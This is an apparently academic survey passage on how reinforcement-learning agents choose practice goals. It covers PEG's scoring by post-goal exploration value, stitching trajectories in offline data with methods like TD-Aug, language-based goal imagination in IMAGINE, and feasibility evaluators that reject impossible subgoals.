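LEXA runs its explorer and its achiever in separate episodes. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (PEG; Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) runs both in a single episode. The goal-conditioned achiever first pursues a goal, and then the explorer takes over. To choose the goal, PEG simulates what the current achiever would do with each candidate and picks the one that leads to the best place to explore from.

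### Returning before exploring

The two-part episode comes from Go-Explore, an algorithm for tasks with rare or misleading rewards. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suspected that two problems, detachment and derailment, held back agents rewarded for novelty. In detachment, an agent explores half of one maze, wanders into another, and forgets how to get back to where it left off. The route back is no longer novel, so the agent gets no reward for following it. In derailment, the random actions an agent needs to make discoveries also knock it off course when it tries to return. If each step has a 5% chance of a ruinous random action, only about 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step route succeed.

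Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited states, with similar states grouped into cells. It picks a cell, returns there without deliberately exploring on the way, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. The simplest way to return is to restore a saved state of the simulator, which is impossible with a real robot. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (*First return, then explore*, 2020) therefore also trained a goal-conditioned policy to return to cells. In two Atari games, the agent also explored with this policy, and by the end of training it was discovering over four times as many new cells as random actions did.

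In another experiment, which restored saved states, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. Go-Explore reliably found ways to reach all four. An agent rewarded for novelty never succeeded, even with 50 times as much experience.

In Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues used hand-designed rules to choose which cells to return to. These rules could, for example, favour cells with few visits or cells that had recently led to new ones. MEGA's preference for rare goals is a more general version of the same idea.

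### Scoring a goal by where it leads

A PEG training episode has two phases, each limited to half the episode's length. In the go phase, the goal-conditioned policy π^G pursues a goal g for T steps and ends in some state s_T, which may be far from g. The explorer then takes over for T_E steps. It is LEXA's explorer, with the same reward for disagreement. Its value function, V^E, estimates how much of this reward it will collect from a given state:

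V^E(s_T) = E [ Σ γ^(t−T−1) · r_explore(s_t) ], summed from t = T+1 to T+T_E

PEG looks for the goal that maximises

E_{s_T ∼ p(s_T | π^G, g)} [ V^E(s_T) ]

where p(s_T | π^G, g) is the distribution of states in which the current policy ends up when given g. A simpler rule would maximise V^E(g), the exploration value of the goal itself, but that assumes the agent will get there. Skew-Fit and MEGA also rate the goal itself, by its rarity, and MEGA needs a separate filter for goals that are out of reach. In PEG, a goal that the policy cannot reach scores badly if the attempt ends somewhere familiar, so no filter is necessary.

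Suppose a maze has a familiar corridor with an exploration value of 1, a nearby junction with a value of 4, and a distant room with a value of 10. A novice policy that heads for the room usually gets no further than the corridor.

| Commanded goal | Value of the goal itself | Where the policy ends up | PEG's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant room | 10 | Room 5%, corridor 95% | 1.45 |
| Nearby junction | 4 | Junction 80%, corridor 20% | 3.40 |

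PEG chooses the junction. A method that scored the goals themselves would choose the room, and the explorer would then start in the corridor in 19 out of 20 episodes. If the policy later learns to reach the room in half its attempts, PEG's score for the room rises to 5.5 and PEG chooses the room instead, even if the policy reaches the junction every time by then.

The agent does not know these probabilities, so PEG uses the world model to estimate the scores. It simulates the current policy pursuing each candidate goal for T steps, then applies V^E to the final state. Hu and colleagues found that one simulated run per candidate was enough, perhaps because their environments were deterministic apart from small variations in the starting state.

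### Searching over goals

Since a goal is a list of numbers, PEG can search for good ones numerically, using model predictive path integral control with 2,000 candidates and five rounds. The first candidates come from the whole range of possible values, such as the limits of each robot joint. After scoring them, the algorithm fits a bell curve to the candidates, weighting each by exp(β · score), then draws new candidates from the curve. Hu and colleagues set β to 1, 2 or 10, depending on the environment. With β = 2, a candidate that scores one point higher than another counts about 7.4 times as much.

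Roboticists normally use this algorithm to plan sequences of actions, which is a much larger search than choosing a goal. For a four-legged robot with eight motor commands per step, a plan for a 250-step go phase contains 2,000 numbers, while a goal contains 29. In the block-stacking environment, PEG took 0.51 seconds per episode to choose goals, and MEGA took 0.48.

### Results on four simulated tasks

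Hu and colleagues tested PEG in four simulated environments, with ten seeds per method. A point had to cross a maze, a two-legged walker had to reach positions up to 12 metres away, a four-legged "ant" had to navigate a maze with several turns, and a robot arm had to stack three blocks. The agents received positions and joint angles instead of images, and never saw the test goals during training.

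All the competing methods used LEXA's world model and learning algorithm, and the new versions of MEGA and Skew-Fit also had the same explore phase as PEG. This makes the comparison much better evidence about goal choice than earlier comparisons between agents that also learned differently. The new version of MEGA did better overall than its original code, so the rebuilding did not handicap it. Without access to the test goals, the original code reached 90% success in the point maze but failed completely in the ant maze and at stacking.

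PEG had the highest success rate in all four environments, and its lead was larger on harder tasks. It stacked three blocks in about 30% of attempts, while every other method stayed close to zero. At picking up one block, it only matched the best alternatives. Once PEG began to stack three blocks, it became slightly worse at the easier goals. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the policy network.

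Halfway through training in the ant maze, PEG had recorded about 68,000 states in the farthest area, compared with about 3,000 for MEGA. MEGA set a few goals there, but its policy failed to reach them.

Collecting data by pursuing badly chosen goals can be worse than collecting it without goals. LEXA, which spends half its episodes on random goals from the buffer, did worse than an agent that collected all its data with the explorer. On the walker, this explorer-only agent also did better than MEGA and Skew-Fit. All these agents still trained a goal-conditioned policy in imagination, so the result concerns which real data to collect.

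Hu and colleagues also tested PEG in the ant maze with parts of the method removed or changed. Success fell to zero without the explore phase, and it fell sharply when random actions replaced the explorer. Performance also dropped when PEG chose goals at random, when it took the best-scoring state from the buffer without searching further, and when it scored goals by the novelty of the journey to them instead of the exploration that would follow.

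### Commands and targets

PEG sometimes sets goals that the agent cannot physically reach. A fifth of the way through training in the ant maze, some of its goals were inside a wall. Those goals disappeared as the policy and the world model improved, but PEG still chose goals near the top wall and outside the recorded data.

A goal can be useful even if it is impossible to reach. In the earlier example, suppose a third candidate is a point inside the wall beyond the junction. The agent heads towards it, slides along the wall, and in 70% of attempts ends up in an unexplored side passage with a value of 6. In the other 30%, it stays in the corridor, which has a value of 1. The goal therefore scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, more than the junction.

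A goal can serve as a target, which is a state the agent should reach, or as a command, which is an input that makes the policy behave in a certain way. A user's goal is a target, but a practice goal can be valuable purely as a command when the resulting behavior produces useful data, even if the agent never reaches the goal.

In RIG, the agent pursues imagined goals and also trains to reach them. PEG separates these roles. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) explains that PEG's policy trains in imagination to reach states drawn at random from the buffer. PEG can therefore send the agent towards a wall without training it to get inside, which limits one of the harms of infeasible goals. For the same reason, the goals PEG commands are a poor guide to its goal coverage, which depends on the states the agent records and then practises reaching.

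Hu and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing goals using one partly trained ant and its buffer. PEG's goals took the ant to the far end of the maze more often than goals at the edge of the recorded data did. This is evidence that a goal can be useful without being a familiar state, but it does not isolate the effect of impossible goals. In another test, PEG did equally well when it started its search from recorded states instead of the whole goal space, although later rounds of the search could still move beyond those states.

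MEGA did very badly when Hu and colleagues let it choose goals outside its buffer. Its rule favors the places the agent has visited least, so it ranks the inside of a wall highest, because the agent never goes there. Choosing freely among possible and impossible goals works only if the agent can predict what will happen when it pursues each one.

### When the simulation misleads

Like LEXA's explorer, PEG relies on its world model in places where the model has little data. In *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Cui and Zhu (2024) found that PEG sometimes chose goals that looked promising in the world model but led to little exploration in the real environment. Their method, CE², groups recorded states that the policy can easily travel between, samples goals from the edges of these groups, and uses PEG's score to choose among them.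 With five seeds per method, CE² did significantly better than PEG and MEGA in five of six environments, and about the same in the point maze.

The score helped in only some environments. In the ant maze and at stacking, CE² did better with PEG's score than with a random choice among the edge states. Using the score to choose among MEGA's rarest states brought no improvement, probably because those goals were beyond the policy's ability and the simulations were inaccurate. The score was harmful when a robotic hand had to rotate a block, because it favoured states in which the block fell out of the hand. These states had high exploration value but taught the agent little about rotating the block.

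Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they adapted PEG to train without regular resets. The adapted version outperformed earlier methods on most of their eight tasks, but it explored the whole space evenly and spent much of its time in areas irrelevant to the task. Their method, MoReFree, chooses starting states or the user's goals about a fifth of the time. This improved results on the three hardest tasks by 13% to 45%. Choosing only those goals made performance worse, so the agent still needed to explore.

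### Practising the routes between goals

A world model can also wrongly predict the path between two states that both appear in its training data. If the data shows a robot stacking blocks but never taking a stack apart, the model may predict stacking well but unstacking badly. A policy that practises unstacking in imagination will then learn from false predictions.

*Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (Duan, Mao and Zhu, 2024) introduces MUN, which replaces the explore phase with a second go phase. The agent pursues one recorded state for up to half the episode, then another. Because MUN picks both at random from the same set, the agent tries to travel between states in both directions and between states from different trajectories. The world model trains on these attempts, so it learns to predict a wider range of transitions. MUN doesn't need a separate explorer or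 an ensemble.

MUN builds the set from the states at the 10 or 20 moments in a batch of trajectories when the agent's actions differed most. In block stacking, these moments include grasping, lifting and releasing a block. The method assumes that unusual actions mark important stages of a task. Duan and colleagues warn that it may choose irrelevant states when the actions are complex or only weakly related to the goal.

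MUN gets more help than PEG did in its original tests, because it alternates its two-goal episodes with attempts at goals supplied by the environment and takes its set of states from those attempts. The versions of PEG and MEGA in this comparison also received the supplied goals, as did a goal-conditioned Dreamer agent with no special exploration method.

Duan and colleagues then tested travel between arbitrary pairs of states. They paired every start with every goal among 15 hand-made block arrangements, 32 positions in the ant maze and 12 positions for the walker. For stacking and the ant maze, they ran ten attempts per pair.

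| Method | Block stacking | Ant maze | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUN | 95% | 96% | 89% |
| MUN, states chosen at fixed intervals | 81% | 89% | 73% |
| PEG with supplied goals | 47% | 93% | 62% |
| MEGA with supplied goals | 42% | 94% | 81% |
| Dreamer with supplied goals | 56% | 75% | 67% |

With blocks, the failure rate was 53% for PEG and 5% for MUN. In the ant maze, their failure rates differed by only three percentage points. All the agents had received the 32 maze positions as training goals, and a robot that can walk down a corridor in one direction may be able to walk back fairly easily. Taking a stack apart requires different actions from building it, so practising the reverse task should matter more with blocks.

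The models' errors support part of this explanation. On transitions pooled from all five methods, MUN's average one-step error for block stacking was 0.0070, compared with 0.0476 for PEG. However, the version of MUN that chose states at fixed intervals had almost the same error, 0.0071, but succeeded 14 percentage points less often than MUN. One-step accuracy therefore cannot explain the whole benefit of choosing states by their actions. Errors over complete simulated episodes differed more: 0.45 for MUN and 0.55 for the fixed-interval version.

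A count of practice goals leaves out where the agent starts. There are 380 possible journeys between 20 different states, but an agent that always starts from the same state can practise only 19 of them. MUN practises many more, so its success on new pairings of start and goal is partly due to wider practice rather than generalisation.

Some changes of state can't be reversed. In a task where a robot slides a puck across a table, the puck can end up out of reach, and the robot then can't bring it back. MUN still did best on this task, but it doesn't filter out goals that are infeasible from the current state, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that it may waste practice on them.

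## Imagining goals that combine separate experiences

MUN has the agent travel between recorded states to fill the gaps between its experiences. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, cannot do this. It has to infer from the recordings which states it could reach by joining parts of different trajectories, then train on those states as goals.

### Familiar states in missing pairs

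Suppose half of a robot's recordings show the arm opening a drawer, which leads from state A (drawer closed, cup on the table) to state B (drawer open, cup on the table). The other half show the arm putting the cup in the open drawer, which leads from B to state C. A user then asks the robot to reach C from A.

If one trajectory goes from A to B and another from B to C, hindsight relabelling pairs A with B and B with C, but never A with C, because it takes goals from later in the same trajectory. Goal coverage still looks perfect, since half the practice goals are B and half are C.

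Value-based methods can bridge this gap by bootstrapping, which means learning one estimate partly from another, as RIG's value update does. If the algorithm relabels the drawer-opening action with C as its goal, the target for that action includes the estimated value of B for reaching C, which the cup recordings have already taught. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning has no such step. It trains the policy to copy the recorded action a in state s, given a goal g that the same trajectory reached later:

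maximise E [ log π(a | s, g) ]

Cloning is simple and stable, but it gives the policy no training on reaching C from A.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give a formal account of this problem. Several policies have recorded the data. The mixture policy, β, chooses actions in each state in the proportions found in the combined recordings, so it can start on one policy's route and continue on another's. Combinatorial generalisation compares the agent's success on two sets of goals:

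gap = success on goals from the futures of β − success on goals from the futures of the individual policies

Cloning trains only on the second set. In a five-state example, one policy travels from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and another from 2 through 3 to 5. No recording connects 2 with 4, however much data the two policies collect. The mixture policy gets from 2 to 4 half the time, because it moves from state 3 to 4 and to 5 equally often.

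A cloned policy may still succeed on a missing pair by luck. Ghugare and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer, which clones behaviour with the type of network used in language models, on a similar five-state dataset with ten random seeds. Three of the ten policies reached the unseen goal because they had learned to ignore the goal and always go up from the starting state, which happened to be correct. The other seven had learned to go right in any state when given that goal. When the researchers changed the data so that ignoring the goal no longer worked, all ten failed.

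### Swapping goals where trajectories meet

Ghugare and colleagues propose a simple remedy. Before training, the algorithm sorts all recorded states into clusters of similar states. During training, it replaces half of the goals as follows:

1. It takes a training example with state s, action a and goal g.
2. It picks another recorded state, w, from the same cluster as g.
3. It replaces g with a state that came later in w's trajectory.

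In the drawer example, s is A and g is B. The algorithm can pick w from a cup recording, which also contains B, and replace the goal with C. Pulling the handle is still the right first action, so the policy can copy it.

To test this, Ghugare and colleagues had to record new maze data, because most of the pairs meant to be unseen in a standard benchmark were already in its training set. With five seeds per method, the remedy improved a simple cloning method on five of six mazes. It also helped on most image-based tasks, even though it measured similarity by raw pixel distance. Ten times as much data barely improved the Decision Transformer, and extra layers had no effect.

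However, the method makes only one join per goal and depends on a good measure of similarity. Two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall may fall in the same cluster, and Lei, Zhang and Wang (2024) point out in *MGDA* that the swapped goal may then be unreachable. They argue that added goals should be diverse and reachable, and that the recorded action should still be the best first step towards them. Their method uses a learned model of the environment to check that w leads to g in a single step, and it outperformed clustering on maze datasets. Drawing goals at random from the whole dataset is simpler but mostly produces unreachable pairs, according to *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025).

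### How far bootstrapping and larger networks go

Bootstrapping joins trajectories exactly only if they share a state, which seldom happens outside small environments. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested how well bootstrapping works with neural networks. Each of their agents practiced moving boxes around a grid for 500 million steps.

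In one test, the agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. A bootstrapping agent was nearly perfect with one box but failed completely with four. It sometimes carried one box onwards before the others had reached the intermediate quarter, which created an arrangement that had not appeared in training. Agents that learned only from complete recorded outcomes did badly even with one box.

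In another test, the agents encountered only familiar states. They practised with one of three boxes already in place, then had to move all three. Most of the agents without bootstrapping also did well on this test, and a larger value network narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of agent.

This seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that extra layers did not help, but the grid agents learned values and collected their own data, while the Decision Transformer learned by copying fixed recordings. Larger networks may therefore help an agent recombine experience in some settings, but they do not reliably replace the missing pairs.

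### Predicting where mixed behaviour can lead

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) introduces TD-Aug, which generates the missing pairs with a learned model. The model predicts which states the mixture policy could reach from a given state and action, including states several joins away.

The quantity it learns is the successor measure, the distribution of future states under a policy, with earlier states counting for more. For a policy π and a set of states X,

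M^π(X | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥0} γ^k · P(s_{k+1} ∈ X | s_0 = s, a_0 = a, π)

Each sample is the state an agent would reach if it followed the policy and stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ. On average, this state is 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps.

The successor measure also satisfies a recursion:

M^π(· | s, a) = (1 − γ) · P(· | s, a) + γ · E [ M^π(· | s′, a′) ]

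Here P gives the distribution of the next state, s′, and a′ is the policy's action there. The future state is either the next state or a sample from the future of the next state. This lets the model learn about long sequences of behaviour from short recordings. In the drawer example, if each behaviour is a single step, the cup stays in the drawer, and γ = 0.9, the predicted future state after opening the drawer from A is B with probability 10%. Otherwise it is a sample from the future of B, which is always C. The model therefore proposes C as a goal from A in 90% of draws, although no recording contains both A and C.

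In the maze experiments, TD-Aug takes a′ from the same recording as s′, so the model can join two recordings only if they contain similar states and actions. In manipulation tasks, a separate network proposes a′, which lets the prediction continue past the end of a recording.

Long horizons make this training fragile. At γ = 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of 500 steps, only 0.2% of the training signal comes from real next states, and the rest comes from the model's own predictions. Lawson and colleagues therefore add real states from later in each recording and bootstrap from them. With their maze settings, real states then supply about 20% of the signal. This adds some bias, because the later states come from one policy and stop where its recording stops. The approach adapts an objective from *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), which uses similar models for planning.

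### Cloning towards imagined goals

Once the model is trained, the policy learns by ordinary behaviour cloning. For each recorded state and action, half of the goals are real later states from the same trajectory and half are samples from the model. Each sample depends on the recorded action, so the policy learns to copy that action for goals that could plausibly follow from it. The model can sample a distant goal in one draw, whereas a model that predicts one step at a time has to generate the whole path and accumulates errors as it does.

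Lawson and colleagues prove that this procedure relates to policy improvement. If the model is exact and all goals are imagined, training is equivalent to drawing goals from the whole dataset and weighting each example by

Q^β(s, a, g) / d^β(g)

where Q^β is the value of the action for reaching g if the mixture policy acts afterwards, and d^β(g) is how often the mixture policy visits g. The proof rests on the fact that, with a reward only at the goal, Q^β equals the density of the successor measure at g divided by 1 − γ. Suppose the recordings turn left and right equally often at a junction, but turning left is three times as likely to lead to g. The trained policy will turn left 75% of the time when given g. This is one step of improvement over the mixture policy. It is not a full search for the best route, because the values assume that all later actions follow the old mixture.

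Lawson and colleagues tested TD-Aug on tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. The data were recordings of short journeys or single manipulations, and the test goals required several of these in sequence. The table shows average success rates over three seeds.

| Training method | State mazes | Visual mazes | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with real goals only | 31% | 29% | 13% |
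| Plus imagined goals that do not cross trajectories | 37% | 40% | Not tested |
| Plus imagined goals from pure bootstrapping | 45% | 33% | 44% |
| Plus imagined goals from TD-Aug | 79% | 56% | 52% |
| HIQL | 30% | 69% | 2% |

In the state mazes, where the agent receives positions instead of images, TD-Aug raised the success rate from 31% to 79%. Clustering averaged 50% across the four state mazes, and a one-step model averaged 46%. The benefit was clearest in the largest maze, where TD-Aug succeeded 54% of the time and the other ways of adding imagined goals never succeeded.

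HIQL, a hierarchical method that sets intermediate goals, beat TD-Aug in the visual mazes but did far worse elsewhere. TD-Aug's 27-point advantage over cloning in the visual mazes was also measured against a weak baseline. A standard image-based cloning network scored 45% without imagined goals, which reduces the advantage to 11 points.

Two of the test settings also differ from the standard benchmark. Lawson and colleagues re-collected the state-maze recordings because the original agents often sat idle at their goals. They found that the baselines did about the same or slightly better with the new recordings. They also created the manipulation recordings, each containing one pick-and-place movement or button press. All the manipulation agents received goals in an "oracle" form supplied by the benchmark, so the 52% does not measure how TD-Aug would perform if a robot had to infer the goal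 from a photograph. With oracle goals, TD-Aug did better on the short recordings than plain cloning did on the original, longer ones (44%).

There are other ways to close the gap besides generating goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains the policy's internal representation to reflect which states follow from which. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) generates whole transitions for unseen combinations of robot tasks, then checks whether they are useful by training on them.

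### Making new goals by swapping words

An agent that can act in its environment can also invent a combination and try it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent called IMAGINE that does this with sentences. It acts in a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. At the end of each episode, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, and these descriptions become goals.

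IMAGINE creates further goals by substituting words. If the known goals include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ by one word, it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then produce "grow green tree". The agent chooses imagined goals half the time. No partner describes when the agent achieves these goals, so it relies on a learned reward function, a network trained on the earlier descriptions to predict whether a sentence matches a scene.

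Colas and colleagues withheld 64 of the 256 achievable goals from the partner's descriptions. These tested five types of generalisation:

| What is new | Example | Success before practice on imagined goals |
|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | Grasp red tree | High |
| The name of an object | Grasp any flower | Low |
| An action with a category | Grasp any animal | High |
| An action with an object | Grasp any fly | High |
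| An action whose effect depends on the category | Grow any plant | About half |

Growing plants is difficult because they need water, whereas animals grow with either food or water. An agent that knows only about animals brings plants food as often as water. Once IMAGINE began to practise growing plants, its reward function rewarded it only for bringing water, and the policy gradually adjusted. Imagining goals could not help with flowers, because the word "flower" never appeared in any sentence the agent knew.

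Average success on the withheld goals, over ten seeds, was 51% without imagination and 76% with it. But 44 of the 64 test goals involved growing plants, where practice could improve success most. A test with more new colour combinations would probably have shown a smaller benefit. The partner also helped by placing the necessary objects in the scene whenever the agent chose a goal.

IMAGINE could imagine 56 of these 64 test goals itself, so most were no longer new to it when it was tested. Colas and colleagues therefore ran a version that discarded half of its imagined goals. On the plant-growing tests, this version did about as well on goals it had never imagined as on those it had, and better on both than an agent without imagination. This suggests that practice on some new combinations transferred to similar ones.

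Later work has mostly expanded the range of goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaced both the simulated partner and the word-swapping rule with a language model. In a text-based kitchen, the model proposes goals that combine two to four subgoals the agent has already mastered, describes what the agent achieved, and judges success. The agent mastered a wide variety of goals, but every episode began in the same kitchen and the researchers explicitly left generalisation aside, so the results do not show whether the improvement on withheld goals carries over to richer language. The training needed to learn each combination separately grows quickly with the number of parts, and *HERAKLES* (2025) focuses on reducing it by reusing earlier skills.

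### Which added goals help

In both TD-Aug and IMAGINE, extra goals helped when they added combinations missing from the training data and enough of the goals were achievable, but more variety alone helped little.

Lawson and colleagues compared TD-Aug with a non-crossing model trained only on real futures within each recording. Goals from that model added 6 points in the state mazes, while TD-Aug's added 48. But the two also differed in horizon, which was 100 steps for the non-crossing model and 500 for TD-Aug, because the non-crossing model did worse with longer horizons. The purely bootstrapped model also used 100 steps but could cross trajectories, so it gives a fairer estimate of what crossing adds. It scored 45%, only 8 points above the non-crossing model. Most of TD-Aug's remaining advantage must come from predicting further ahead and relying more on real data.

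Goals that cross trajectories can also be too inaccurate to help. In the visual mazes, the purely bootstrapped model did worse than the non-crossing one, which Lawson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of bootstrapping in a learned latent space. In the state mazes, they also used imagined goals to train the value function of another method, contrastive reinforcement learning. Only TD-Aug's goals raised its success rate substantially, from 4% with real goals to 36%. The rate was 9% with purely bootstrapped goals and 2% with non-crossing ones.

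IMAGINE's controls separate the effects of coverage and accuracy more directly. Of the 136 new sentences its rule can produce, 56 describe withheld goals, and the rest are meaningless, such as "go bottom top", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp". Replacing the rule with a perfect generator, which proposed all 64 withheld goals and nothing else, did not improve test results. But when Colas and colleagues added enough random sentences to double the number of useless goals, imagining goals no longer gave a statistically significant benefit. Random sentences alone had no significant effect either, so the improvement did not come simply from training on more varied inputs.

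The agent's network must also be able to use the new combinations. IMAGINE's policy processes each object separately with the same network, so what it learns about one object can apply to another. When Colas and colleagues replaced this design with a network that processes the whole scene at once, success on withheld goals was 17% without imagination and 15% with it.

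## When the proposed goal is impossible

Many of the goals that IMAGINE made by swapping words were meaningless or impossible, and other goal generators make similar mistakes. An image model may produce an image of a puck halfway through a wall, and a planner may propose a real state that the agent can no longer return to. Each attempt at such a goal wastes time, and the agent may keep trying if the value function wrongly rates the goal as close.

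### States that do not exist and states that are out of reach

In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues distinguish feasible goals, which the agent can reach from its current state, from two kinds of infeasible goal. A permanently infeasible goal matches no state the agent could ever reach. A temporarily infeasible goal is a real state that the agent cannot reach from its current state but could reach from another.

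Their main example is a grid world from an earlier paper, *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024). The agent crosses a grid with lava, collects a sword and a shield in either order, and then has to reach a monster that guards the reward. Stepping on lava ends the episode, and so does reaching the monster without both items. Each state belongs to one of four groups: no items, sword only, shield only, or both. Because the agent cannot drop an item, it can reach all four groups if it starts with no items, two if it starts with one item, and only one if it starts with both. Seven of the 16 pairings of a starting group with a goal group are therefore impossible.

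A picture of the grid with no agent in it is a permanently infeasible goal, and so is a picture of the agent on a square surrounded by lava. A picture of the agent holding only the shield is feasible at the start of an episode but becomes infeasible once the agent picks up the sword.

The agents in these experiments generate states to use as subgoals on the way to a final goal that the environment sets. They do this at test time as well as in training, so the subgoals are not strictly practice goals, but the estimates behind them can be wrong in the same way. A planner looks for the shortest route, so it tends to select impossible subgoals when their estimated distances are too low. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting pursuit of infeasible subgoals delusional behaviour.

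### What hindsight relabelling leaves out

Hindsight relabelling usually takes its substitute goals from later in the same episode, so every relabelled pair of state and goal is feasible. The network therefore gets no relabelled examples of unreachable goals, and its estimate for such a goal depends on which feasible pairs look similar. For example, an agent that holds the sword cannot reach a state where it has only the shield. But a picture of the agent two squares away with only the shield looks much like a picture of it two squares away with only the sword, so the agent may estimate that both are two steps away.

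Taking substitutes from anywhere in the episode helps a little, since it can pair a state where the agent has the sword with an earlier one where it didn't. But an agent that picks up the sword first goes from no items to sword only to both, skipping the shield-only group. No episode contains both a sword-only and a shield-only state, so relabelling within episodes never pairs them, however many episodes the agent records. States that do not exist never appear in any episode. This is why Zhao and colleagues argue that more training cannot correct these errors.

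Failed attempts at the original goals supply some examples of failure, but only for goals the agent has already wasted time on. RIG also relabels with imagined goals, some of which will be impossible. However, its reward depends on distance in latent space, so an agent that reaches a state resembling an impossible goal image still gets nearly the full reward, and the reward doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

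### Learning how many steps a goal takes

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is a feasibility evaluator, a small extra network that learns alongside the agent and can reject proposed goals. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the fullest account of it. Let D(s, g) be the number of steps the current policy takes to get from state s to goal g, which is infinite if it never arrives. The probability of arriving within τ steps is

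P(D ≤ τ) = P(D = 1) + P(D = 2) + … + P(D = τ)

The evaluator learns the distribution of D from single transitions. After a step from s to s′, it applies the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the goal, and infinite if the episode ended at s′ without matching it.

Suppose the evaluator initially estimates that every state is three steps from some goal. If the goal is feasible, the states next to it soon get the correct value of 1 + 0 = 1, their neighbours get 2, and accurate distances spread outwards. If the goal is infeasible, no transition reaches it, so no update uses a distance of zero. Each round of updates over all states then adds 1 to every estimate, raising it from 3 to 4, then to 5, and so on without limit. The evaluator can therefore learn that a goal is impossible without anyone labelling it as impossible, provided the goal appears in the training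 data.

The evaluator represents the distribution as a 16-bin histogram. The last bin covers everything from 16 steps upwards, including "never", so the evaluator cannot distinguish an impossible goal from a feasible one 20 steps away. Adding more bins would raise this limit. Replacing each number of steps t with γ^t turns the same histogram into an estimate of the discounted value, so a planner that works with values can use it too.

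Zhao also covers goals that describe a set of states, such as any square within one step of a given position. Removing the infeasible states from the set does not change the probability of reaching the goal, so the goal is impossible only if every state in the set is infeasible.

### Adding the missing pairs

The evaluator's update rule works only on the goals it receives, so Zhao draws them from three sources:

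| Source of the goal | Share of training | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same episode | 50% | Accurate distances to nearby goals |
| Another episode in the same grid | 25% | Real states that are out of reach, and distant feasible ones |
| The goal generator | 25% | States that do not exist |

Goals from other episodes supply the missing pairs of sword-only and shield-only states. Only generated goals include states that never occur in the environment.

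Each source of training goals does badly by itself. In the earlier experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that training only on same-episode goals gave accurate estimates for feasible goals but poor ones for both kinds of infeasible goal. Training only on goals from other episodes made estimates of short distances inaccurate and led to the lowest success on new tasks. Training only on generated goals worked well for nonexistent states, but the estimates for other goals were too poor for the agent to succeed.

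The generator needs different training data from the evaluator. Training it on pairs from separate episodes would teach it to propose more unreachable states, so Zhao and colleagues trained it only on states from later in the same episode and gave the evaluator the full mixture.

### Fewer impossible subgoals and more success

In the main experiment, an agent called Skipper trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares, all with a lava difficulty of 0.4. Skipper generates candidate states, links them in a graph using estimated distances and rewards, and plans a route through the graph. The researchers ran 20 random seeds and tested each agent on 80 new grids, 20 each at difficulties of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, which average to the training difficulty. The agent always started without either item and as far as possible from the monster.

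About 3% of the generator's candidates were states that did not exist, and about 5% were real but unreachable states. Adding the evaluator made the distance estimates for both kinds much more accurate. Zhao reports that significantly fewer plans then used either kind as the next subgoal and that success on the new grids rose, but shows these changes as curves without giving percentages.

An agent that depends on a chain of subgoals is more vulnerable, because one impossible subgoal ruins the whole plan. LEAP, the other planner in these experiments, searches for a single chain that leads to the final goal. If each of three subgoals independently had an 8% chance of being infeasible, 22% of the plans would contain at least one infeasible subgoal. The actual problem was worse, probably because the search tends to select false shortcuts. LEAP failed so often on the full-sized grids that Zhao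 and colleagues tested it on 8-by-8 grids instead, where the evaluator also improved its success on new tasks.

The best training mixture depended on the environment. In the sword-and-shield world, Skipper had the most success with a half-and-half mixture of same-episode and other-episode goals, which fits an environment where most of the infeasible goals are real states. In a simpler version, the agent always starts with both items, so no real state becomes temporarily unreachable, and replacing the other-episode goals with generated ones worked best. The 50/25/25 mixture is a compromise for when the designer doesn't know which kind of infeasible goal will be most common.

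An evaluator can also screen the imagined transitions an agent trains on. In a further test, Zhao used a simple model that predicts one step ahead, and discarded an update whenever the evaluator put the chance of reaching the predicted state in one step below 5%. Value estimates became more accurate, and success on the 50 training grids rose. Screening addresses the false predictions that can mislead agents such as LEXA and PEG, but the test did not cover long chains of imagined steps or new tasks.

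All these experiments used grid worlds in which a program could calculate every true distance and check exactly whether a state matched a goal. With camera images, the matching test would have to be designed or learned. The test grids also had the same rules as the training grids, so the results show that the evaluator can recognise impossible goals in new layouts, but not whether it can do so in an environment with different rules.

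### How favouring rare goals can multiply errors

Skew-Fit and MEGA favour rare states. Applying the same preference to a generator's output could favour the generator's mistakes, because a faulty sample often lies where the generator had few real examples to learn from and assigns a low density.

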